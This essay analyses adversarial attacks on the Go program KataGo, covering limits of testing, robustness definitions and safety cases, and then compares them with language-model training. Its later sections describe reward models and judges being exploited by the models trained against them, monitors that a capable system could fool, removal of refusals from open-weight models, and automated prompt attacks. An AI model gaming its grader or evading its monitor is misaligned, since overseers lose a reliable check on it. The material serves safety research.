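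The 24 test positions came from games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo. Each already contained a ring, and the networks had to find the moves that would save it. The adversary played each position 30 times against each network. It succeeded about 70% of the time against the convolutional network but only 24% against the hybrid.

The researchers also tested how well both networks predicted who would own each part of the board at the end of the game. Predictions range from −1 (certainly White) to 1 (certainly Black), so the squared error is 4 for a prediction that is certain but wrong, 0 for one that is certain and right, and 1 for a prediction of 0, which means undecided. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid.

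The convolutional network would have done much better by answering "undecided" every time, so it was systematically wrong about the rings, not merely unsure. The hybrid's average error was about what it would have been if it had always answered "undecided", but that average may have come from a mixture of good and bad answers. A network that was confidently wrong 27% of the time and right otherwise would have an average error of 1.08, and being wrong that often would fit the hybrid's rate of losses quite well.

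The hybrid was also better at judging ladders. The researchers froze each trained network and added a small extra part to predict, from the network's internal data, whether a chased group would escape. These predictions were 59% accurate for the convolutional network and 80% accurate for the hybrid. Random guessing would have been 50% accurate, since half of the ladders in the data ended in escape.

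These are real improvements, but the test was much easier than the one that the self-trained transformer failed. Nobody trained a new adversary against the hybrid, and KataGo's retrained networks had also done well against the original adversary before losing to new ones. The two networks were small. Every game began with a ring in place, so the test did not measure how easily an opponent could get either network to form one.

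Mixing convolutional and transformer blocks may have helped more than attention alone would have. In tests on a 9 by 9 board, a network of only transformer blocks won about 40% of its games against a set of small KataGo networks. One with only convolutional blocks won 55%, and the best mixture won 61%. So the self-trained transformer may have been a poor example of what attention can do in Go.

### Self-play, AlphaZero-style training or deep learning?

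Convolutions do not appear to be the cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect either AlphaZero-style training, in which a network learns from games it plays against itself using search, or deep learning more generally. They consider self-play the most likely cause, because a program that plays only against versions of itself may learn a way of judging groups that fails on cyclic ones.

The early effects of Wu's repair support a version of this explanation. Wu had a few tenths of a per cent of KataGo's training games start from ring positions. About two months later, the network's policy and value outputs had changed dramatically in many of those positions and were still improving. The network could evidently learn more about rings once it had examples. Wu took this as a sign that rings had appeared in a much smaller share of the ordinary training games.

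The ten-block convolutional network trained on human games also misjudged rings badly, although it had never played against itself or learned from the results of a search. Strong human players don't often fight over large rings either, so their games would have given it very few examples. One small network is weak evidence, but it suggests that the scarcity of rings in the training games matters more than whether humans or programs played them.

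But the scarcity of cyclic groups in training can't be the whole explanation. Over the nine rounds of attack and retraining, the victim programs trained on many of them, yet learned each variation more or less separately.

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had suggested that a blind spot and self-play might together lead to endless repairs. A network that can't recognise rings in general might learn to avoid them in the top left corner. The attacker would then move to the top right, and the network would learn to avoid rings there while forgetting about the top left. The attacks did keep changing over the nine rounds, but the victims kept beating the old ones, so forgetting was not the problem.

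Poor generalisation is a common complaint about neural networks of all kinds, so deep learning itself may still be the reason the programs misjudge cyclic groups. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in image classifiers, where changes too small for a person to notice can make the network give a wrong answer. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap slightly, so an attacker can greatly disturb one feature by slightly activating many others.

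In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this idea in toy networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. The more the features overlapped, the easier the networks were to attack, and training the networks on attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could show only that the internal data of more robust versions was easier to break into separate features, which they take as a sign of less overlap.

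Nobody appears to have measured superposition in KataGo, and it doesn't seem a natural explanation for why the network misjudges rings. Attacks on images usually look like noise, while the cyclic attack depends on one recognisable shape and a person can learn it. Superposition could still contribute if the network stores its estimate of a ring's safety close to other features, but unlike Wu's account, this explanation doesn't predict which positions the network will misjudge.

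The evidence favours a weaker form of Wu's hypothesis, in which networks learn a shortcut for judging groups because it almost always works, and see too few large rings to replace it with a rule that covers all groups. Convolutions may make the shortcut easier to learn, which would explain the hybrid's advantage, but the transformer shows that they aren't required. It is still unknown whether the shortcut consists of counting liberties more than once.

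### Attempts to read the networks

Settling that question would require tracing a liberty count through the network's layers. In the 2023 discussion, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's policy network thought it was probably not very hard to get a rough idea of why the cyclic attack works. They added that a group looking at a related problem with liberties hadn't got very far.

A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero, points to older positions in which the program could not tell that a large group was one move from capture. The commenter concludes that such networks learn many overlapping rules of thumb and never a correct general method. If so, there may be no single liberty counter, and the ring would be one of several shapes on which the rules of thumb fail. The cyclic adversary's training history is consistent with this. Midway through training,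 it was beating KataGo without search by capturing large groups that were usually not rings.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) explains evaluations, including KataGo's, by finding properties that some positions have and similar ones lack. For AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, the method finds three properties that hold after the move but not after any of KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives. Such an explanation can show that closing a ring changes KataGo's evaluation, as the paired positions already did, but not how the network arrives at that evaluation.

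Transformers may be easier to study from the inside. *Chessformer* (Monroe et al., 2026) describes a chess network that keeps separate data for each square, so researchers can trace both its attention and its internal activity to particular squares. The ResTNet researchers had already mapped attention in Go. In a game with a ring, one map highlighted exactly the white stones that survived to the end, although they were spread across the whole board. KataGo's recent move to transformers gives researchers a much stronger network to try the same methods on.

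## What test games and ratings can certify, and what a worst-case claim needs

Suppose a program plays $n$ independent games and loses none of them. If its true chance of losing a game is $p$, a clean record like this has probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% limit is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%, because any higher loss rate would make the record even less likely:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

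With 100 games the limit is about 3%, and with 400 it is 0.75%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million games.

After KataGo's first training on cyclic positions, Wang and colleagues tested its May 2023 network against their original cyclic adversary. KataGo used 1,600 visits a move and won all 400 games. On that evidence, its loss rate should be below 0.75%. The retuned adversary then won 47% of its games, more than sixty times that limit, against the same network at 4,096 visits a move.

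The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to games like those in the sample, and all 400 were against the same opponent. Testing against many different players would leave a similar gap, because an opponent who rarely appears has little effect on the overall loss rate.

The more than 56 million training games KataGo played before Latest can't fill the gap either. KataGo is both the winner and the loser of every self-play game, so a tester would have to count a particular blunder instead of losses. Even if KataGo never lost a large ring through misjudgment in those games, the formula would limit the rate of such losses only to about one in 19 million games between copies of KataGo. That limit wouldn't cover games against the cyclic adversary, which causes the blunder in nearly every game it plays.

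### One player, three ratings

The Elo formula from the first section, turned around, converts a win rate $w$ into a rating difference:

$$d=400\log_{10}\frac{w}{1-w}$$

The cyclic adversary scored 97.3% against Latest at 4,096 visits, which corresponds to a rating difference of 623 points. Latest has an estimated rating of 4,500 with 512 playouts and is stronger with 4,096 visits, so the adversary should be rated above 5,120, nearly 1,280 points higher than the best human in 2022. A player with that rating would lose to the best human less than once in 1,500 games.

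The adversary's games against people give a very different Elo rating. On the KGS server it ranked at about 17 kyu. Wang and colleagues convert amateur ranks to Elo for another program using the European Go Federation's rating scale, which has about 100 points to a rank. On that scale, a 17-kyu player has roughly 400 points and the top European professional has 2,830. The Federation's formula gives the weaker player about one win in 340,000 games, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,210 Elo points. The professional's Elo rating is 2,979, so the adversary's is about 770.

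| Opponents | Adversary's result | Implied Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Latest at 4,096 visits | won 97.3% | above 5,120 |
| ELF OpenGo at 80,000 playouts | won 3.5% | about 3,820 |
| People on KGS | about 17 kyu | about 770 |

These figures are rough because the ratings for both programs assume that ELF OpenGo would beat the best human 90% of the time. Its 20–0 record against top professionals excludes only win rates below about 83%, the lower limit of a two-sided 95% confidence interval. Using 83% instead would lower both ratings by about 100 points, which is trivial compared with a gap of more than 4,000.

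The contradiction comes from chaining results together, because Elo assumes that odds multiply. The adversary's odds against Latest are 36 to 1, and a player rated 4,500 has odds of about 43 to 1 against the best human, so the adversary's odds against that human should be about 1,560 to 1. The 36 to 1 figure comes directly from games, but the multiplication fails when one player wins by exploiting a flaw that others don't exploit.

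A rating still predicts how KataGo will do against opponents who play roughly as its past opponents did, and that includes nearly everyone who will ever use it. It is also a sensible guide to which of two networks gives better advice about ordinary positions, but a poor one to which is harder to exploit. Victim 9, the product of the nine rounds of retraining, is weaker than Latest in ordinary play, yet at 4,096 visits no adversary has won more than 59% of games against it, compared with 97.3% against Latest.

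### Testing for very rare failures

Engineers had run into the limits of testing long before, with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for a failure, and they would have only that one failure to base their estimate on.

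Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

They allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in service but can be tested very quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Go programs are closer to this exception than to an aircraft. KataGo can play millions of games without human opponents, so its developers could measure a loss rate of one in a million against a fixed opponent, at least when it searches little on each move, and a shortage of games does not explain why its weakness to the ring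 went unnoticed.

The choice of games was the harder problem. Choosing test inputs is central to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), which points out that they must be statistically representative of the inputs a program will receive in use. Strictly speaking, a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment. Engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another, because they did not know how to measure how demanding each environment was. The same problem arises when a Go program faces a trained adversary, which is a new environment for it.

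Littlewood and Strigini also mention large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Developers of an ordinary product might reasonably leave such a fault alone, but attackers who can choose the inputs may be able to trigger it on the first day.

A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. For example, KataGo's rule against early passing stopped the pass attack but made the program blunder in sekis. Only a long period of running without failure after a repair can give confidence that it hasn't introduced a worse fault.

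These arguments concern extreme reliability, but more modest targets are sometimes achievable. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly for the most critical software, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

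### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

Developers of language models have a related problem, because they may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to answer billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use results from the smaller set of queries to predict failures in the larger one.

A model can answer the same query in different ways, so Jones and colleagues estimate the probability $q$ of a harmful answer to each test query. This probability can be above zero even if the first answer was harmless. They convert $q$ to a score, $-\ln(-\ln q)$. Among the riskiest queries, the highest score expected from $n$ queries rises almost linearly with $\ln n$, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger $n$.

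Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a $q$ of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has a $q$ of 1%. Then $-\ln q$ has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase in queries divides $-\ln q$ by 1.5 again. The forecast $q$ is about 5% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful accuracy for an event that may never have occurred in the test. But the method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge real ones may. In Go, this would mean forecasting KataGo's worst result in a million games from its results in a thousand, with the same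 kinds of opponent throughout.

Other methods reduce the number of samples needed to measure a rare failure. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), plain sampling cannot practically measure probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference between the two versions. For a given query, 500 of these samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, while a failure that rare would probably not appear in 500 plain samples.

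Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare failure by splitting it into a series of more common steps. They generate random prompts, keep those that produce the worst behaviour, try similar prompts, and repeat. If each of three stages keeps the worst tenth, and a fifth of the prompts tried after the third stage cause a failure, the estimated probability is $0.1^3\times 0.2$, or one in 5,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers.

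Their estimates varied substantially with the source of the prompts, and they warn against reading them as rates of failure in real use. Eshra and colleagues also note that red-teaming finds failures without showing how common they are. The same limitation applies to an adversary in Go, whose 97.3% win rate measures what a determined attacker can do to KataGo, not how often an ordinary user's game will go wrong. A better estimate of how often ordinary games go wrong would be useful, but it would not lower the adversary's win rate.

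### Three definitions of robustness

The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) observes that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. A claim of dependability is therefore useful only if it specifies exactly what it covers. Tseng and colleagues offer three definitions of robustness that such a claim about a Go program could use.

They define human robustness with a thought experiment. An all-knowing observer watches the program play and may hand any of its decisions to a "person of ordinary skill", a phrase borrowed from patent law. The program is human-robust against a given set of opponents if the observer can never find decisions on which the person would consistently and deliberately do substantially better. In Go, doing substantially better would usually mean winning a game that the program was about to lose.

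The observer chooses the moment, so the person doesn't have to predict where the program will go wrong, but the person must choose the move without hindsight. The word "deliberately" excludes beginners who save a ring by accident because they capture every loose stone they see. The definition also needs a stated set of opponents. Otherwise every program would fail because of one absurd opponent, an otherwise unbeatable player that resigns as soon as it detects that a human is playing.

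None of the programs that Tseng and colleagues defended meets even the weakest form of this standard, because an amateur who took over in time could nearly always save the ring. A program doesn't have to play perfectly to be human-robust. It could still lose to a stronger program or miss half-point endgame moves that good players also miss.

Training-compute robustness is the lowest price of a successful attack. For a program $\pi$ and a target win rate $w$, it is

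$$C_w(\pi)=\min_{T}\,\{\text{compute}(T): T \text{ trains an adversary that beats } \pi \text{ at rate } w \text{ or more}\}$$

where $T$ ranges over every way of training an adversary, and the adversary may use no more compute per move than $\pi$ does. An attack that works shows that the price is no higher than what the attack used. Showing that the price is no lower would mean ruling out every cheaper way of training, which nobody can do. Published costs of breaking a program are therefore only upper bounds, and they can fall whenever someone finds a better method.

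An attacker who repeated the victim's whole training would get an equally strong player, which should win half its games against the victim. That amount of training is therefore an upper bound on what a 50% win rate requires. Anyone can download KataGo's weights, though, so an attacker can get an equal player with no training. A meaningful claim about how much training it takes to beat KataGo has to set the win rate well above 50% or rule out copying.

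An attack's compute is commonly given as a share of the victim's training compute, but this can mislead readers about how hard the victim was to beat. The adversary that beat the transformer had used 467% of its victim's compute, including the earlier training it inherited, while the adversary that beat the May 2024 network had used 9%. The gap arose because the transformer was trained with very little compute and its adversary's total included earlier training against KataGo, not because the transformer was fifty times harder to beat.

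Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program overcomes an adversary as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself whose amount of search is fixed. A program lacks this kind of robustness if it improves much more slowly against some adversary. Their published win rates, converted to Elo, show that KataGo gained little against an adversary from sixteen times as much search.

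| Program | Adversary | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Program's gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 network | Continuous | 65% | 27% | 280 |
| May 2024 network | Big | 75% | 56% | 149 |
| Victim 9 | Adversary 9 | 59% | 42% | 119 |

In ordinary games, sixteen times as much search would add about 590 rating points, at the rate Wang and colleagues estimated for an earlier KataGo. Even if gains shrink at these search depths, the last two rows fall far short of that.

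A program can be robust by one definition and not by another. Victim 9 recovers quickly from the atari adversary when it searches more, so it is fairly inference-compute robust against that opponent. But a person could easily avoid the blunder, and training the adversary took less than 5% of the compute used to train victim 9, so victim 9 does badly by the other two definitions.

### How much a failed attack is worth

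One successful attack refutes a claim that a program is safe against a given kind of attacker. A failed attack rules out only that attack, but it can still be evidence that the program is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the attack method finds weaknesses when they exist.

The nine rounds of retraining give a rough estimate of how often an attack run misses a real weakness. Adversaries 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against victims that adversary 9 later beat, so three runs out of nine missed one. At that rate, a tester who initially gives a new program a 50% chance of being vulnerable would lower it to 25% after one failed run and to about 4% after three. Given the history of these programs, 90% would be a more sensible starting point, and one failed run would lower that only to 75%.

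The 4% figure is also correct only if the runs fail for unrelated reasons, but they share a search method and a network design, and often a starting point. If they all miss the same kind of attack, the third failure adds very little evidence to the first. Trying a different training method, or having a strong player look for weaknesses by hand, would be a better use of the effort.

Projecting how much compute an unfinished attack will need is also risky. The retuned adversary was still improving against the May 2023 network when its training stopped. Wang and colleagues estimated by eye that it might need about 10,000 GPU-days to pass a 90% win rate. They thought it plausible that much more retraining would put KataGo beyond the reach of any practical attack. The big adversary then started from the retuned one and, after only 293 more GPU-days, won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network,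 which had received over twice as much cyclic training. The networks and win rates differ, so this doesn't refute the projection, but anyone who had relied on 10,000 GPU-days as a measure of KataGo's protection would have greatly overestimated it.

### A sample claim for KataGo

A claim specific enough to test might read:

> KataGo's May 2024 network, at 4,096 visits a move, loses at most 5% of its games to any opponent within the following limits. The opponent uses no more than 600 visits a move, and an attacker with gray-box access could train it in 300 V100 GPU-days, starting from any published adversary. Games are played on a 19 by 19 board under Tromp–Taylor rules with a komi of 6.5.

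A test result has to state the rules, because the pass attack depends on how the players score dead stones and the gift attack depends on a particular ban on repetition. Naming the network is just as important. Retuning the cyclic adversary against the May 2023 network reduced its win rate against Latest from 97.3% to 56%, and it won only 13% of its games against another retrained network of a different design. Results against one version do not carry over reliably to another, even an older one.

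An attacker's starting point can matter more than its compute. The big adversary took 3,671 GPU-days to train, including the training it inherited from earlier adversaries, so this attack would not disprove a claim about attackers who start from nothing and have 300 GPU-days. But the earlier adversaries are public, so attackers can start from them. Each new publication can reduce the compute the next attacker needs, so a claim like this needs an expiry date or a promise to test it again.

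The big adversary shows that the claim is false. Narrower claims do better.

| Opponents covered | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any adversary trained as above with 300 GPU-days | The big adversary won 75% after 293 | False |
| Any adversary trained as above with 30 GPU-days | No published attack this cheap, and no proof that none exists | Unknown |
| The gift adversary, with KataGo at 512 visits | It lost all 200 games | Supported, with a limit of 1.5% |
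| The continuous adversary | It won 3% | Probably true |
| People who have studied the attacks | Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits | Doubtful, but nobody has published a test on this network |
| People playing ordinary even games | Years of play against earlier networks without a known exploit | Well supported |

A person who wants a practice partner needs only the claim in the last row, while someone betting money on KataGo's games against strangers would need the claim in the first. No number of ordinary test games could establish that first claim, and it would still fail if the permitted loss rate were raised from 5% to 50%.

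### What a proof can offer

A Go program can prove one narrow kind of claim, that no opponent can ever capture a particular group of stones. KataGo finds such groups, called pass-alive, with an algorithm that Benson published in 1976.

To check Black's groups, the algorithm lists them and the separate regions into which Black's stones divide the rest of the board. A region is vital to a group if every empty point in it is a liberty of that group. The algorithm discards each group with fewer than two vital regions, then each region that borders a discarded group, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The groups that remain are alive. To capture one of them, White would have to fill one of its vital regions first, but filling the last empty point there would leave White's stones in that region without liberties while Black's group still had liberties in another.

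The corner group from the first section has two vital regions, the single points A1 and C1, so it passes the algorithm's test. With a white stone on B1, the points A1, B1 and C1 form one region. That region is still vital, but it is the only one the group has, so the algorithm discards the group.

The guarantee holds against every opponent, including a perfect player and any adversary trained in the future. It doesn't depend on having a representative sample of games or guessing an attacker's budget. But it covers very few of the groups that matter in the middle of a game. Players normally leave a group unfinished while they can still defend it in time, and the algorithm reports both a group like that and a ring that is about to die as not proved, so its result can't be used to warn that a ring is in danger.

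The proof of Benson's algorithm also doesn't cover the code around it. The rule against early passing relied on the algorithm, but nobody had proved that refusing to pass was safe, and in sekis it wasn't. A guarantee for KataGo's play as a whole would have to cover its network, its search and every line of play an opponent could choose. Nobody has a practical way to check all those lines, because Go has about $10^{172}$ positions.

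### Putting the evidence into a safety case

KataGo's developers could combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, which would state a claim about a particular version, divide it into smaller claims, and give evidence for each. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* groups all test results as empirical evidence, but the Go results are a reason to separate them by who chose the opponent.

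Ordinary matches and ratings would support claims about normal use. Games against published adversaries would support a claim that known attacks no longer work, and the $3/n$ limit applies to each adversary separately. Benson's algorithm could support a claim that KataGo never abandons an unfinished position by passing, provided other tests covered sekis. A claim about future attackers would need adaptive testing, in which a team trains new adversaries against the finished version and reports the budget, access and starting points it used.

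Adaptive testing takes little compute compared with building the program. In the nine rounds of retraining, a new adversary took an average of 568 GPU-days, or 1.4% of the compute that went into the May 2024 network. Three attempts from different starting points would use about 4%. To make the result informative, the team should set the amount of compute in advance and treat a failed run as grounds for trying another method. It should also measure the final win rate in fresh games, because the best of an adversary's many saved versions may have scored well partly by luck.

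If one of these adversaries beats KataGo, retraining KataGo until that adversary loses shows only that the program resists known attacks. To test whether it resists future attackers, KataGo's developers would have to train a new adversary against the retrained version. They would have to repeat this for every release, because any change to the network can introduce a new weakness.

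## Whether the lesson holds beyond Go

Go players and AI researchers have given several reasons why the attacks on KataGo might be a poor guide to other AI systems. Some concern Go and the conditions of the attack, and others concern the kind of failure involved.

### Every imperfect player loses to someone

Gleave later recalled that about half of the people who commented on the project in advance thought Go programs were extremely unlikely to have such a weakness, while the other half thought the weakness too obvious to be worth demonstrating. Both groups were usually very confident. The attacks can seem inevitable in hindsight, because any program that plays imperfectly loses to some opponent.

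The objection is right that a winning opponent had to exist. But theory didn't predict that a beginner-level player could be that opponent, that training it would take only 10% to 14% of KataGo's compute, or that KataGo would lose by making a mistake an amateur could easily avoid. A comparable failure in another system would have to take relatively little compute to cause and be easy for a person to avoid.

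### Practice against a frozen copy

The cyclic adversary played about a million games against a series of fixed KataGo versions, which could not adapt to its play. Someone using a chatbot on a company's servers can't easily practise on that scale without attracting attention, and the company can update the model at any time.

This limits who can discover an attack more than who can use one. Pelrine beat Leela Zero with a method he had learned from games against KataGo. Attackers also have a frozen copy of every model whose developer publishes the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes such models as particularly hard to protect. Users can easily remove a model's trained refusals, and the developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

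Developers can also create these conditions themselves, without any attacker, when they train one model against another.

### Learned graders as fixed targets

Many language models learn partly from a second trained model that scores their answers. This second model is called a reward model if it has learned to predict people's preferences. It typically stays fixed for long stretches while the language model produces large numbers of answers and shifts towards those that score well.

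This closely resembles victim-play, with the grader as the victim. Training looks for answers $y$ to questions $x$ that get the highest average score from a fixed grader $g$. If $q$ is an answer's true quality, that average splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[g(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}[q(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[g(x,y)-q(x,y)]$$

A grader's score combines the quality of an answer with the grader's error. The developer wants to raise the quality, but raising the error improves the score just as much. Even if a test on ordinary answers finds that the error is small, training can move the model towards unusual answers that the grader badly overrates.

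FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) applies this reasoning to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Most proposals use helper systems to train or check a main system, and the essay predicts that these proposals will fail if the main system exploits its helpers. It rates the risk as high for training on a reward model and low to medium for imitation, where the main system copies examples and gains little from exploiting a helper.

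Experiments have since produced this kind of exploitation. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), models trained against graders that mark each step of a solution reached near-perfect scores while their true accuracy stagnated. Some of the gain came from changes in style. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that language models that judge maths answers without special training for it are also easy to exploit. The answers that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions, which are much less conspicuous than the giant ring of stones in the Go attack.

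Better graders don't necessarily solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Gao and colleagues showing that the gap between score and true quality grows predictably as a model is optimized more heavily for the score. According to the survey, graders that reason before scoring do better than quick graders on validation tests, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once another model trains against them. Accuracy on such tests is therefore a poor guide to which grader is harder to exploit, just as Elo ratings were for KataGo's networks.

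A reasonable reply is that the grader has to be accurate only about the answers the current model gives, not about every possible answer. Developers can collect human ratings of the model's latest answers, retrain the grader and continue, with a penalty that stops the model from changing too much between rounds. On this view, exploitation mostly increases the amount of human feedback that training needs.

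This is a good defence of training in which people can judge the answers. Such training also differs from the nine rounds in Go, because a developer can stop much sooner than the adversaries did, each of which kept training until it usually won or ran out of compute. But the survey reports that repeated retraining brings diminishing gains. The remedy also depends on people recognising bad answers, so they can't correct the grader if the work is too complicated for them to judge.

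Developers can also train the reward model, which grades a language model's answers during training, on attacks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that language models trained with reward models hardened in this way drifted less from their starting point and gave answers that another language model preferred. This is a stronger result than resisting a list of old attacks, because the language models were training against the hardened reward models. However, the language model that judged the answers might have shared some of the reward models' errors.

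### Is Go an easy case or a hard one?

Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Board*, treat Go as a relatively easy place to achieve robustness and expect more complicated settings to be harder. Go has fixed rules and an exact result, and a program can practise against itself as the attacker for as many games as its developers can afford. A language model has no comparable definition of losing. It also faces a trade-off that hardly arises with rings in Go, because refusing every doubtful request would turn away many people with legitimate ones.

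In other respects Go was a hard case. KataGo learned almost entirely from games between copies of itself, and those copies rarely attacked rings. Language models learn from text by an enormous number of people, so fewer situations should be completely new to them. Research on image recognition gives this some support. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which image classifiers became harder to fool when they were larger or had learned from more unlabelled images. It also cites studies that conclude scale alone is not a full solution.

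Broad training data help only if they cover the relevant cases. The small network that learned from a million human games still misjudged rings, because people seldom fight over them either. Someone attacking a language model can likewise look for requests that few people have written before.

### Errors of skill and errors of purpose

KataGo was trained only to win, and it lost its rings because it misjudged them. The attacks are therefore no evidence that a capable system will acquire aims its developers didn't intend, or conceal them. A language model could resist every known attack and still have a hidden objective, the possibility that concerns Seth and Sankarapu.

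The two problems can be connected during training, however. If a grader wrongly gives high marks to flattering or misleading answers, its error of skill changes what the model being trained learns to do. Similarly, a monitor that watches a more capable system for signs of bad intentions provides little protection if the system can find behaviour that the monitor misjudges. So the Go results are relevant to the tools that developers use to shape and check a system's aims, although they provide no evidence about the aims themselves.

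### The optimistic reading

KataGo's history also supports a more hopeful view. The program remained an excellent practice partner throughout. Researchers found the flaw before it did any serious harm, and Wu's retraining stopped nearly every attack it targeted. Tseng and colleagues report that new attacks took more compute to find than an attack on an undefended KataGo.

That increase was irregular, but retraining did make KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply, which may be good enough for a Go program. If a user loses to a new kind of ring, the developers can add it to the training and nobody is worse off.

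Failures are more serious in other systems, because a developer can repair a model that has given someone dangerous information but can't take the information back. Attackers also have more reason to look for weaknesses in a system that guards something valuable. KataGo's flaw lasted for years partly because few people were looking for it, whereas criminals and paid testers both look for flaws in language models. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes through its public contests to break AI models, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. With so many people searching, someone is more likely to find a flaw early, but they may not report it.

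### Attacks on other game-playing programs

In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studied a more intrusive attack on programs that learn by self-play. The attacker chooses when to remove one of the victim's legal actions. In the smallest game, a three-card version of poker, the attacker learned to stop the victim from betting with the best card.

Kujur compared this with removing actions at random in larger versions of a simple game called Leduc poker. The last three columns give the victim's average result per hand.

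| Situations the victim can face | Nothing removed | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

In the largest game, the victim lost 4.8 times as much under learned removal as under random removal. Part of that gap could come from the two methods affecting different numbers of situations. When Kujur made those numbers equal in the smallest Leduc game, learned removal was still about 2.2 times as damaging.

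Ordinary randomness was also poor preparation for a deliberate attack. Training with actions removed at random reduced the victim's average loss from 2.45 to 1.82, and training against a fixed set of random removals didn't help at all. KataGo's self-play was similarly limited because the random noise in its search almost never produced an attack on a ring.

Unlike the attack on KataGo, though, Kujur's attack changes the game by taking away the victim's best moves. Even a perfect player would do worse without them, so the losses don't show that the victim made a mistake a person would have avoided. KataGo had every legal move available and chose the wrong one. Kujur also tests only tiny games and leaves full-sized poker to future work.

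Samvelyan's football experiment is closer to Go, because TiZero kept all its normal actions. The search divided the pitch into 160 areas by ball position and kept the worst situation it found in each. This produces a varied collection of weaknesses, whereas a Go adversary usually ends up repeating one attack. Samvelyan also used a related method to find prompts that make language models misbehave, and trained models on the results to make them more resistant. Developers tested and improved Meta's Llama 3 models, among others, this way.

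### Does scale make language models more robust?

People who expected KataGo's strength to make it reliable might also expect size to make language models reliable. Howe and colleagues, including Gleave and Tseng from the Go project, tested this on models with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Most tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email was spam. An automated attack added text to the input, and it succeeded if the model then failed on an example it had previously got right.

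Without special training, larger models were sometimes more robust and sometimes not. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, the smallest model failed under attack almost every time, while a model with 12 billion parameters failed less than 20% of the time. But in spam detection, one model was more vulnerable than another about a fiftieth of its size. In a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference.

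Howe and colleagues then retrained the models on successful attacks, much as Tseng and colleagues had done with KataGo. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. To reach a given level of robustness, larger models needed fewer examples but more compute. The protection also carried over to a weaker attack. When the attackers moved their text slightly within the input, the larger models kept most of their protection, but a bigger move defeated models of all sizes. Retraining had a similar limit in Go, where it stopped the known attacks but not new kinds of ring.

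The study also measured how much more an attacker must spend when the defender spends more. For a fixed success rate of 2%, the results roughly follow

$$A = k\,D^{s}$$

where $D$ is the compute spent on defensive training, $A$ is the compute the attacker needs, and $k$ and $s$ are constants for a given model. At every model size tested, $s$ was below 1. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would only double the attacker's costs. An attacker who also spent four times as much would therefore succeed more often than before.

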